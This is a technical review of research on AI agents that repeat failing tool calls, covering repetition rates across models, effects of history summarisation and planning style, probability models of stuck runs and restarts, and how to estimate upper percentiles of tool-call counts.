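After an error, models made some change to the call 32.9% of the time. By subtraction, they repeated the call and succeeded in only about 3% of cases. This figure is approximate because the numbers behind it seem to be medians over models. Identical retries almost never worked in this environment.

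Loop escape gives a lot of weight to runs that are already stuck. Suppose nine agents each have one failed call and then recover, while a tenth makes the same failing call 41 times until the harness stops it. Of the 49 failures followed by another call, 40 lead to an identical failure, so loop escape is only 18% even though nine of the ten agents recovered at once. This may partly explain why Shen and colleagues found so much repetition, while Woo and colleagues, who mostly looked at the response to a first error, found that most of the models they tested were reluctant to retry.

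Shen and colleagues also found that models making more tool calls tended to solve fewer tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls and solved 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. However, the overall correlation was only −0.18, which is too weak to support a strong conclusion.

Their results on recovery over time are harder to interpret. For Claude Sonnet 4, the chance that a correct action followed a mistake was 40% at steps 2 and 3, 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell steadily from 29% to 10%. Shen and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models stay stuck once they enter a trap. That could be right, but agents that recover easily may finish early, which would lower the rates at later steps even if no individual agent got worse at recovering.

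### Testing every model at the same stuck moment

In ordinary runs, each model gets into different situations, which may explain why one repeats itself more than another. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by freezing runs at chosen moments, including some with repetitive histories.

1. They ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks of coding, web browsing and office software.
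2. They read the runs and picked out steps at which the history contained repetitive actions and the context held enough evidence for the agent to choose correctly.
3. They saved everything the agent could see at that step, namely the task, the history and the latest observation.
4. They gave this snapshot to each model and collected its next action, with the sampling temperature at zero.
5. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the reasoning and action took proper account of the history. The right response was to notice the repetition and try something else.

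The table gives the share of these snapshots on which a model got the lowest of three possible scores, meaning its action clearly conflicted with the history.

| Model | Clear failures on repetitive histories |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
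| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-reasoner did slightly better than all of these, at 21.3%, but its evaluation was incomplete because some snapshots did not fit in its context window. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the rate by only four percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also built snapshots in which the environment had explicitly flagged an erroneous action. Ten of the 13 models had fewer clear failures on these than on the repetitive histories. Models seem to respond somewhat more easily to an error message than to signs that they are repeating their own actions.

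Small differences in the table don't mean much, because o4-mini agreed with human annotators only 76% of the time on a sample of 160 snapshots covering several kinds of problem.

These rates also differ from those in the first table because they estimate how often a model carries on badly once it is in a repetitive situation, not how often it gets into one. Since all models received the same snapshots, most were reading a history written by another model. In Gumaan's experiments with games, a recorded failure affected moves the model favoured differently from moves it would not have made. A model might therefore find it easier or harder to break out of another model's loop than its own.

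### One step at a time or a full plan

Otani and colleagues compared two ways of organising an agent's work. In the first, which is the usual cycle, the model chooses one call at a time. In the second, the model writes out all its calls at the start and the harness runs them in order. The model replans the remaining steps only if a call fails. The tools, examples and other settings were the same, and each configuration ran three times.

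The table shows some of the larger differences, along with one exception. GraphQ and GrailQA contain questions about facts in a knowledge base.

| Model and benchmark | Repeats, one step at a time | Repeats, full plan | Accuracy, one step at a time | Accuracy, full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 35.8% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 29.3% | 1.9% | 69.1% | 84.5% |
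| Gemini-3-Flash, HotpotQA | 45.5% | 5.9% | 51.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 6.3% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 0.4% | 1.5% | 61.5% | 51.7% |

With the weakened search tool, a full plan lowered Gemini-3-Flash's repeat rate on HotpotQA from 66.9% to 13.9%.

Otani and colleagues suggest two reasons, both conjectures. An agent with a full plan reconsiders only after a failure, so it has fewer occasions for a short-sighted retry. It must also write a plan that leads all the way to the answer, which may push it to change its strategy. If the first reason is right, part of the difference arises only because an agent that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to repeat itself. Dividing the number of repeats by the number of failed calls would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for this.

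A full plan did not help every model. Qwen3-235B repeated calls slightly more often with a full plan on four of the five benchmarks, though its rates were below 3% throughout. GPT-4.1-mini rarely repeated a call either way.

The two reasoning models in the study, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, repeated calls most. Reasoning protected models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, but it evidently doesn't protect them from exact repeats in a search task.

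The accuracy columns suggest that repetition hurts accuracy much more in some cases than in others. When GPT-5-mini planned one step at a time on HotpotQA, the share of tasks with repeated calls was 33 percentage points higher, but accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. For Gemini-3-Flash on GraphQ, a similar increase in repetition came with a 17.2-point drop in accuracy. Under this rule, a single repeated call is enough for a task to count, and an agent allowed 30 calls can easily waste one and still complete the task.

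### Summarised histories

In Chen and colleagues' harness, the model summarizes the history once it passes a set length. The harness then keeps the instructions, the task, the six latest messages and the summary. The limit was 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models and 1,400 for the Gemini models, whose runs were shorter.

| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summarised history |
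|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Summarising clearly raised the loop rate in five of the seven models. It made practically no difference for Llama-3.1-8B, and the increase for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is small enough to be chance. Shorter limits made Qwen3-8B loop more often, in 51.0% of runs at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. The increase over the full history is even larger when measured by action. Under the 4,096-token limit, 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's actions were part of loops, compared with 6.6% with the full history.

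The estimated effect of summarising on Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate depends on which runs are compared. The rate was 61.9% in runs long enough to trigger a summary and 21.3% across all runs with the full history, a ratio of 2.9. Part of that gap arises because long runs contain more loops anyway. On the tasks that triggered a summary, the loop rate with the full history was 33.1%, which lowers the ratio to 1.9. This ratio probably still overstates the effect slightly, because a loop can itself make a run long enough to trigger a summary and so put the task in the comparison. Over all 300 tasks the ratio is 1.6, which avoids the selection problem but includes many short runs in which the harness never produced a summary.

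Most of the extra loops seem to come from the agent losing track of what it has done. With summaries, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that was still in the context, close to the 29.0% of runs that repeated a call with the full history. In another 32.1% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already replaced with a summary.

A summary that lists past actions did not work well as a remedy for loops in Qwen3-8B. With a summary that kept a ledger of actions already tried, 62.7% of runs contained a loop, which is no better than with the ordinary summary. With a trace of every executed call, the figure was 52.0%. This is odd because Chen and colleagues also found that a one-line record of a call discouraged an immediate repeat about as well as the original record. One possible explanation is that an agent has many chances to overlook an entry during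 a full run, while the earlier test covered a single decision.

Chen and colleagues also tried deleting old rounds without summarizing them, keeping only the latest six whenever the history reached 12. The loop rate was 37.0%, compared with 29.0% with the full history, and the success rate was 28.3%, compared with 31.7%. Wan and colleagues found a similar version of periodic clearing helpful, but the two results are compatible because many CodeGym tasks, unlike a maze, require the agent to remember what earlier calls returned.

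### Do loops cause failures?

Chen and colleagues split each model's runs with summarised histories into those with at least one looping action and those with none.

| Model | Failure rate of looping runs | Failure rate of loop-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
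| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

A loop is therefore a useful warning sign, especially in the stronger models, which rarely fail without one. But runs that loop often still succeed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the percentages correspond to 49 failures in 103 looping runs and 23 failures in 197 loop-free runs. A harness that stopped every run at its first looping action would have ended 54 runs that went on to succeed, along with the 49 that failed.

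Loops could cause failures by using up the agent's allowance of steps, but task difficulty could produce the same numbers even if loops had no effect. Suppose that 104 of the 300 tasks were hard and 196 were easy, and that the agent failed 60% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones, whether or not it looped. If it looped on 80 of the hard tasks and 23 of the easy ones, 47.7% of looping runs and 11.7% of loop-free runs would fail, almost exactly as observed.

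Run length creates a similar problem. An agent stops when it solves its task, so one that is failing for some other reason runs longer and has more chances to loop. With summarised histories, looping actions made up 4.1% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps but 42.8% of steps 16 to 20, counting only the runs that got that far. Its looping runs averaged 10.5 more actions than its loop-free runs, but only about 6.5 of the extra actions were looping actions. The other four or so were presumably ordinary work, which suggests that these tasks needed more steps or were going badly in other ways.

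Another analysis by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With full histories, Qwen3-8B's odds of failure were 1.62 times as high on tasks with a loop as on tasks without one. The odds were 2.00 times as high on tasks in which the agent repeated a call and got a new result. Those repeats gave the agent new information, so they are unlikely to have caused the failures. The length or difficulty of the tasks is a better explanation, and it could also explain much of the association between loops and failure. The difference between 1.62 and 2.00 may be due to chance, but if wasted calls were the only reason loops are associated with failure, productive repeats should have shown little or no association with it.

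One test suggests, though only indirectly, that a larger token budget would do little to help agents stuck in loops. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two unnamed open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. One of them reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the limit hardly changed its success rate, so it had not failed for lack of tokens. The evidence about loops is indirect because these attempts may have contained other unproductive work besides repeated calls.

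Comparing runs of the same task with and without loops would control for task difficulty, but it would not show how many failures loops cause, because an early mistake could lead to both a loop and a failure. To measure that, researchers have to change how often agents loop and see how the success rate changes.

Chen and colleagues did this by training models against their own loops. If each avoided loop had lowered the chance of failure by the difference in the table above, the training would have raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by about 9 percentage points and Qwen3-14B's by about 7. Qwen3-14B gained 7.2 points, but Qwen3-8B gained only 0.8, even though its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. Most of Qwen3-8B's looping runs would therefore probably have failed anyway. However, the training changed more than the loops. Both models also finished much sooner, and some of Qwen3-8B's runs may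 have ended before the agent had done enough work to succeed.

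## Why a few stuck runs create a long tail in tool-call counts

Most agents that recover from an error do so quickly, but a few take much longer. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted the steps agents took to fix 600 errors without help in browser and desktop applications. The median fix took two steps and the longest took 78. A few long runs can dominate the upper percentiles of call counts while barely moving the median. Simple probability models show how this happens and that two different causes can produce identical counts.

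### A constant chance of escape

Suppose an agent has to get one operation to work, such as writing a file. Let $N$ be the number of calls it makes, up to and including the first one that succeeds. If every call succeeds with the same probability $q$, the agent is still failing after $n$ calls only if all $n$ of them failed, so

$$P(N > n) = (1-q)^n.$$

The average number of calls is $1/q$. With $q = 0.5$, the average is 2 and 99% of runs need at most 7 calls. Each further call multiplies the share of unfinished runs by the same factor, so this tail is exponential and not heavy.

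The recoveries that Duan and colleagues timed don't fit this model. A median of two steps requires $q$ to be at least 0.29. The longest of 600 recoveries would then take roughly 20 steps, but the longest they observed took 78.

### A small share of stuck runs

Now suppose that 95% of runs have an escape probability of 0.5 and the other 5% have one of 0.02. The tail is the weighted average of two exponential tails:

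$$P(N > n) = 0.95 \times 0.5^n + 0.05 \times 0.98^n.$$

The table compares this mixture with two models in which all runs are alike. The last one has the same average as the mixture.

| Escape probability | Median | Mean | P95 | P99 | P99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 in 95% of runs, 0.02 in 5% | 2 | 4.4 | 8 | 80 | 194 |
| 0.227 in every run | 3 | 4.4 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

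Adding enough stuck runs to make up 5% of all runs raises the median by one call but raises P99 from 7 calls to 80. The stuck runs average 50 calls each, so they contribute 2.5 of the 4.4 calls in the overall mean, or 57% of all calls.

P95 hardly shows the problem here, and is even lower than in the uniform model with the same mean, because the stuck runs make up exactly 5% of the total. If they made up 10%, P95 would rise from 8 to 35, while P99 would rise only from 80 to 114.

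The mixture is heavy-tailed only in the loose sense, because its tail eventually decays exponentially. After a dozen or so calls, almost all the unfinished runs are stuck, and from then on the tail shrinks slowly, by about 2% per call.

The mixture's average escape rate also falls over time. At the first call, 48% of runs succeed. Among runs that have failed eight times, only 6% succeed at the next call, and the rate eventually approaches 2%. The rate falls only because the easier cases finish first, as with the unequal tasks behind the SWE-bench figures.

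### Escape that becomes harder with each failure

The escape rate could also fall because each failure makes the next one more likely. In a simple model, call $k$ succeeds with probability $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Here $c$ acts as the total weight of the useful calls and $k$ as the weight of the failing ones, which grows by 1 with each failure. With $c = 1$, the chance of success is 1/2 at the first call, then 1/3, then 1/4.

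The chance of failing at call $k$ is $k/(c+k)$, and multiplying these chances gives the tail:

$$P(N > n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{c+k} = \frac{\Gamma(n+1)\,\Gamma(c+1)}{\Gamma(n+c+1)} \approx \Gamma(c+1)\, n^{-c}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large $n$. The tail now follows a power of $n$, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so it is heavy in the strict sense. With $c = 1$, the tail is exactly $1/(n+1)$. Half of all runs then succeed at the first call, but P95 is 19 calls, P99 is 99 and P99.9 is 999.

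The mean is the sum of $P(N > n)$ over all $n$ from 0 upwards. With $c = 1$, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without bound. The mean is infinite whenever $c$ is at most 1, and otherwise it equals $c/(c-1)$. A harness with a call limit always produces a finite average, but that average depends on the limit. With $c = 1$, the average is 4.5 calls under a limit of 50 and 6.8 under a limit of 500.

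Whether real agents have a tail like this depends on how the escape probability changes after many failures. In Gumaan's small models, each further failure raised the probability of the failed call, but by less than the one before. If the escape probability settles at a constant, the tail eventually becomes exponential again.

The chance of escape could also fall faster than it does in the model. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) models the effectiveness of a language model's debugging as falling exponentially with each attempt. If effectiveness means the chance that an attempt succeeds, some runs would never escape. For example, if the chance starts at 50% and halves after each failure, 29% of runs never succeed.

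### Different causes with the same counts

In the reinforcement model, all runs start out alike and get steadily more stuck. Suppose instead that each run keeps one escape probability throughout, but that this probability varies from run to run. Let it follow the Beta$(c,1)$ distribution, which has density $c\,q^{c-1}$ between 0 and 1. Averaging the constant-probability tail over all runs gives

$$P(N > n) = \int_0^1 (1-q)^n \, c\,q^{c-1}\, dq = \frac{\Gamma(n+1)\,\Gamma(c+1)}{\Gamma(n+c+1)}.$$

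This is exactly the tail of the reinforcement model. When $c = 1$, the runs' escape probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with a million call counts, a researcher could not tell whether each run had its own fixed escape probability or all runs were identical, with the chance of escape falling from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on with each call.

The counts in the 95/5 example could also arise if every run had the same chance of escaping, starting at 48% at the first call and falling to 6% after eight failures and then towards 2%. Any mixture of fixed probabilities can be matched this way. But a mixture can't always match a chance that changes within runs, because the average escape rate in a mixture can never rise. A rising rate would therefore show that the chances change within runs.

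To separate the two causes, researchers can stop a run after, say, eight failures and sample the next call many times, both from the full history and from a copy that ends after the first failure. Both versions have the same task and the same early choices. If the escape probability is fixed, the success rates should differ only by chance. If each failure makes another failure more likely, the success rate should be lower with the full history.

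A third version, cut just before the first failure, would show whether the first failed call committed the agent to a bad approach. If it did, the agent was also stuck from early on, but because of something that happened in that run rather than because of the task.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports a related experiment on four hard coding tasks. After the agent gave three invalid tool responses in a row, the harness cleared the conversation but kept the edited files. None of the 20 runs with this reset succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it. The invalid responses no longer ended runs, but average cost rose by 57%. This is some evidence that the conversation history was not the only problem. But the tasks were so hard that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

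### Evidence on recovery times

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, studied how many turns Qwen3-8B took to fix failed calls to a Python interpreter while solving problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with a limit of 50 turns. Most of the errors it eventually fixed took only a few turns, and the number of fixes dropped sharply as the turns increased. The researchers conclude that a model that hasn't fixed an error within a few turns tends to be stuck.

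The sharp drop does not support this by itself, because the count includes only errors that the model fixed. A constant escape probability of 0.5 would also give a sharp drop, with half of the errors fixed at the first turn, a quarter at the second and an eighth at the third. The escape rate at each turn is the number of errors fixed at that turn divided by the number still unresolved at the start of it.

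The study's total call counts are better evidence. Runs averaged 7.7 calls, but the 95th percentile was at the limit of 50. If every run had the same constant chance of ending after each call, an average of 7.7 would put only about 0.1% of runs at the limit, not 5%. The chance of ending must therefore fall as a run continues or differ between runs. Failed calls show a similar pattern. Runs with a correct answer had a mean of 2.0 failed calls and a median of 1, while runs with a wrong answer had a mean of 14.6 and a median of 4.

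One step of the PruneTIR method is close to a within-run experiment. If an error persists for two more turns, the harness deletes the failed attempts and samples a new call from the history before the error. Adding this step raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.6% and lowered the average number of calls from 7.4 to 4.9. If problem difficulty alone determined the probability of escape, sampling again should not have reduced the number of calls. But the improvement could have come from either removing the failures or replacing a bad approach, so the result doesn't show that each failure made escape less likely.

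*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports how often a model recovers from failure, correctly counting only the tasks still unsolved before each round of repair. Qwen3-4B passed the tests on 40.1% of coding tasks at its first attempt. Over four rounds of repair, it then solved 5.3%, 2.0%, 0.4% and 0% of the remaining tasks. In total, it solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had failed at first.

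This is a much steeper fall than the reinforcement model allows, since choosing $c$ to match the first rate gives a second rate of 25%. A crude mixture of easy and impossible tasks fits better. If 45% of tasks had a 90% chance of success at every attempt and the rest had none, the first three rates would be roughly 40%, 7% and 1%. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for most of the fall. But the first attempt was also the only one without failed code in the context, so agents getting stuck after a single failure could produce a similar drop.

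Studies of code repair point to both the model's reasoning and the difficulty of the problem as reasons for getting stuck. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found that models made most of their successful fixes within two passes, then kept returning to the same places with similar changes. It attributes this to the model's own reasoning and rejects the idea that the remaining problems were harder. The stall alone can't establish that, since models would also stall on harder problems. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), every model failed on the same few problems even with four rounds of repair, which suggests that those problems were hard. Llama 3.1 8B also recovered late on one problem in that study, solving it on the third repair after three failures.

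Fixed differences may also explain a result that looks like learning. Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The agents could plausibly have reused what had worked before, as Duan and colleagues suggest, but a type of error that an agent has already recovered from is also likely to be one it finds easy.

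### When to stop

Let $h_k$ be the chance that call $k$ succeeds after $k-1$ failures, $v$ the value of a success and $s$ the cost of a call. The next call is worth making if

$$h_k\, v > s.$$

If the escape rate never rises, the harness should stop as soon as this condition fails, because every later call would also cost more than it is expected to return. If the rate can rise, as when a server is briefly down, the stopping rule must also account for the expected return from later calls.

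In the reinforcement model, stopping becomes worthwhile when $k$ exceeds $c(v/s - 1)$. If a success is worth 20 calls and $c = 1$, the agent should stop after 19 failures. In the 95/5 example, with the same value, it should stop after nine failures. If a success in that example is worth more than 50 calls, the agent should never stop, because even a stuck run has a 2% chance of succeeding at each call.

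Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive nearly the same rule for the running time of security tools. One of their scans, which normally took less than an hour, ran for six because a tool kept investigating a single parameter. They assume that running times have a power-law tail with index $c$, and find that the best time limit is $c\,v/s$, where $s$ is now the cost per unit of time. In their model, setting the limit too long does much less harm than setting it too short, so they advise a generous limit when the index is uncertain. They did not test the formula on measured running times.

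*The Debugging Decay Index* instead sets the cutoff at the number of attempts after which effectiveness has dropped by a chosen percentage. This cutoff is easier to apply, but it doesn't account for how much a success is worth. Even after an 80% drop, another call may be worth making if success is valuable and calls are cheap.

### When restarting helps

The decision to stop depends only on the average escape rate, so it doesn't matter why the rate falls. For restarting, the reason matters a great deal. Jain and Vedam compare the two options for an agent that has failed $t$ times and has $r$ calls left:

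$$P_{\text{continue}} = 1 - \prod_{k=t+1}^{t+r}(1-h_k), \qquad P_{\text{restart}} = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{r}(1-h_k).$$

If the escape rate falls as a run gets longer, restarting is more likely to succeed than continuing. But the rates must be measured over repeated attempts at the same task. If they fall only because the hard tasks are left over, restarting one of those tasks is no more likely to succeed than continuing it.

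In the 95/5 example, suppose the harness restarts the agent after every eight failed calls, with no overhead. If runs get stuck by chance, each restart has a 95% chance of producing a good run, so the mean falls from 4.4 calls to 2.4 and P99 falls from 80 to 11. If instead 5% of the tasks are hard, and the escape probability on them is 0.02 per call in every attempt, restarting changes neither figure.

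Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) showed in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that luck alone can produce a heavy tail in another kind of search. Their programs searched for solutions to logical and scheduling puzzles by making choices and backtracking at dead ends. To rule out differences between puzzles as the cause, they ran a program 10,000 times on a single puzzle, changing only the random seed. On one puzzle, half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The estimated tail indices for their puzzles were between 0.10 and 0.67, low enough for the mean to be infinite.

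They also proved that restarting removes such a tail. If the program restarts after every $m$ steps and $S$ is the total number of steps, then

$$P(S > s) = P(N > m)^{\lfloor s/m \rfloor}\, P(N > s \bmod m).$$

The first factor shrinks exponentially as $s$ grows, however heavy the original tail was. On one puzzle, 70% of runs without restarts failed to find a solution within 300 backtracks, compared with about 0.01% when the program restarted every four backtracks.

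One logistics problem took an average of 1,861 backtracks to solve with a cutoff of 16, but 147,816 with a cutoff of 4 and 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is optimal when the distribution of running times is known. For unknown distributions, they proposed attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, whose expected total running time is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Gomes and colleagues found that this schedule was often too slow in practice.

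Wörz and Lorenz proved in 2021 that, under mild conditions, restarting after some cutoff helps whenever the running time is long-tailed. A running time is long-tailed if the chance that a run lasts any given amount longer approaches certainty as the run goes on. The mixture example does not meet this definition, because a stuck run always has a 2% chance of finishing at the next call. Restarts can still help in that example, so a long tail in this sense isn't necessary.

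### Restarts with coding agents

Unlike these search programs, agents often need many calls to make any progress. Jain and Vedam recorded five attempts at each of seven coding tasks by two models, with a limit of 30 calls, and ran the tests after every action to find the first success. They then calculated from these recordings how restarting every 16 calls would have changed the results.

| Model | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls |
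|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.6% | 26.3% |

DeepSeek never succeeded before call 11 and often needed more than 20 calls, so restarting mostly discarded useful work. Restart schedules like those Luby and colleagues proposed did even worse, with success rates of 0% for DeepSeek and 46% to 67% for Luna. Luna's small gain came from a single failed attempt at one task. Over 19 tasks, restarting barely changed Luna's success rate, which was 68.2% with restarts and 68.4% without.

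The models of escape above describe retries of one failed operation better than a whole coding task, because an agent's chance of finishing the task at the next call rises as it reads files and writes a fix.

Waiting too long to restart also makes success less likely, because fewer calls remain for the new attempt. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates this effect for individual runs. In one run on an issue in the Django web framework, the expected success of a restart fell from 0.62 at step 7 to 0.12 at step 32.

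Instead of using a fixed cutoff, a harness could predict which runs will fail and replace them with fresh attempts, but accurate predictions don't guarantee a benefit. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if they continued, and a detector flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate changes by $0.5p - 0.05$ under Jain and Vedam's formula. It rises by 35 percentage points when $p$ is 0.8 and falls by 5 when $p$ is zero.

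*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that using a trained predictor to stop coding runs that were likely to fail, and then restarting them, modestly raised the share of issues solved, by up to 4.0%. With Qwen3.5-9B, restarting from scratch used 12.1% more tokens, even after counting the tokens saved by stopping early.

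## How to measure the upper percentiles of tool-call counts

Stuck runs show up mainly in the upper percentiles, as in the 95/5 example. These percentiles are harder to measure than an average because they depend on only a few runs and change with the choice of tasks, and a call limit can hide them completely. The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Choose what to count: all calls, failed calls, or calls after the first error.
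2. Fix the set of tasks and the call limit before looking at any results.
3. Run as many different tasks as the budget allows, and repeat each one a few times to see whether the same tasks get stuck every time.
4. Record how each run ended: with a correct answer, with a wrong one, with the agent giving up, with a crash, or at the limit.
5. Report the median, mean, P95, P99 and maximum over all runs, along with the share of runs at the limit, the success rate, and the numbers of tasks and runs.

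The three counts in step 1 measure different things. The hypothetical price-list run from the first section made nine calls, of which six failed and eight came after the first error. The total is the best guide to cost, while the number of calls after the first error shows how hard it was for the agent to recover. Only some runs contain an error, so a report on recovery has to state which runs it includes. If one run in five contains an error and the rest are counted as zero, P95 among the runs with errors equals P99 among all runs.

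Counting repeated failures also requires one of the matching rules from the first section. *Feedback That Backfires* reports both an exact-match repeat rate and a second rate that sorts the named arguments before comparing calls, so a call that gets around a ban only by reordering those arguments still counts as a repeat.

The limit should be in the same unit as the count. *EmailBench* allows 15 iterations, but an agent can make several calls per iteration. In one failed attempt to sort an inbox, the agent made 29 calls before it ran out of iterations.

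### Estimating a percentile from ordered runs

With $n$ runs sorted from shortest to longest, the estimate of the percentile at level $u$ is the value at position $un$, with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 1,000 runs, the P99 estimate is the 990th value. With fewer than 100 runs, the position rounds up to $n$, so the P99 estimate is the length of the longest run.

Software often interpolates between neighbouring values instead, which can change the result a lot when there are few runs. Suppose the longest of 20 runs made 80 calls and the second-longest made 8. The rule above gives a P95 of 8. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2025) gives an interpolation formula that yields 76.4. It describes this formula as the default in the Python library NumPy, but NumPy's default uses a slightly different position and yields 11.6. A report should therefore name its method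 or have enough runs for the choice not to matter.

The ordered values also provide a confidence interval, and this doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let $Q_u$ be the true percentile and $N_{(r)}$ the $r$-th value in order. If each run independently has a chance $u$ of falling at or below $Q_u$, the number of runs that do so follows a binomial distribution. Therefore

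$$P\big(N_{(r)} \le Q_u \le N_{(s)}\big) \ge \sum_{k=r}^{s-1}\binom{n}{k}u^k(1-u)^{n-k}.$$

For a continuous quantity, the two sides are equal. Call counts are whole numbers with many ties, which can only raise the coverage. The researcher picks $r$ and $s$ so that the sum is at least 0.95. For example, *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives the 85th and 97th of 100 ordered values as a 95% interval for P90.

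Intervals in the middle of the distribution are much narrower in practice. According to *Confidence and Assurance of Percentiles* (2024), the 42nd and 58th of 99 ordered values form a 90% interval for the median. In the 95/5 example, these two values would typically be 1 call and 2 calls. For P99, the interval is wide even with 1,000 runs. It goes from the 983rd value to the 996th. In the example, these would typically be about 50 and 115 calls, while the true P99 is 80.

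### How many runs are enough

You can't learn much about the runs beyond P99 from a sample that contains none of them. Each run has at most a 1% chance of being one, so the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent runs is at most $1 - 0.99^n$. This upper bound reaches 95% at 299 runs for P99, compared with 59 for P95 and 2,995 for P99.9.

Those are minimums. With 299 runs, the longest run is a 95% upper confidence bound on P99, but it may be far above P99. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives a sample size of about 700 for a two-sided interval around P99 with just under 95% confidence. Lehmann and Paromau found that 10 to 25 repetitions were enough for useful intervals, but they were training machine-learning models and looked at less extreme percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th. They note that percentiles in the tail need more observations.

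With 100 runs of the 95/5 example, the estimate of P99 is the number of calls in the second-longest run. In 95% of such samples, it would fall between about 7 and 150 calls. Two groups could test the same agent correctly and get estimates of 10 and 140.

The maximum has a different problem. It tends to grow with the number of runs, because a larger sample has more chances to include an extreme run. In the example, the median of the maximum is 98 calls in 100 runs, 212 in 1,000 and 326 in 10,000, while the true P99 stays at 80. In the reinforcement model with $c = 1$, each tenfold increase in the number of runs makes the maximum about ten times as large. The maximum is still worth reporting because it shows how many calls the harness has allowed in one run, but only alongside the number of runs, since the maximum of a large study can't be meaningfully compared with that of a small one.

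### Repeated runs of one task

These sample sizes assume independent runs. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if some tasks are hard in every attempt, the sample contains less information about other tasks than 300 runs on separate ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, treats the pooling of such repeats as a known statistical error and gives the standard correction. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the design effect is

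$$1 + \rho(m-1),$$

and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size. The formula applies to averages, including the share of runs above some count. For P99, the relevant correlation is therefore how strongly one run beyond P99 predicts another on the same task.

The correlation $\rho$ depends on why runs get stuck. If 5% of the tasks are hard and have an escape probability of 0.02 in every attempt, $\rho$ is about 0.19. With ten runs per task, the design effect is 2.7, so 300 runs give about as much information as 110 independent runs. If runs get stuck purely by chance, $\rho$ is zero and all 300 runs count as independent.

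If 5% of tasks are hard, a random set of 30 tasks has a 21% chance of containing none of them. The measured P99 is then around 7 calls instead of 80, and running the same tasks more times won't correct it. With 300 different tasks, the chance of missing all the hard ones is negligible.

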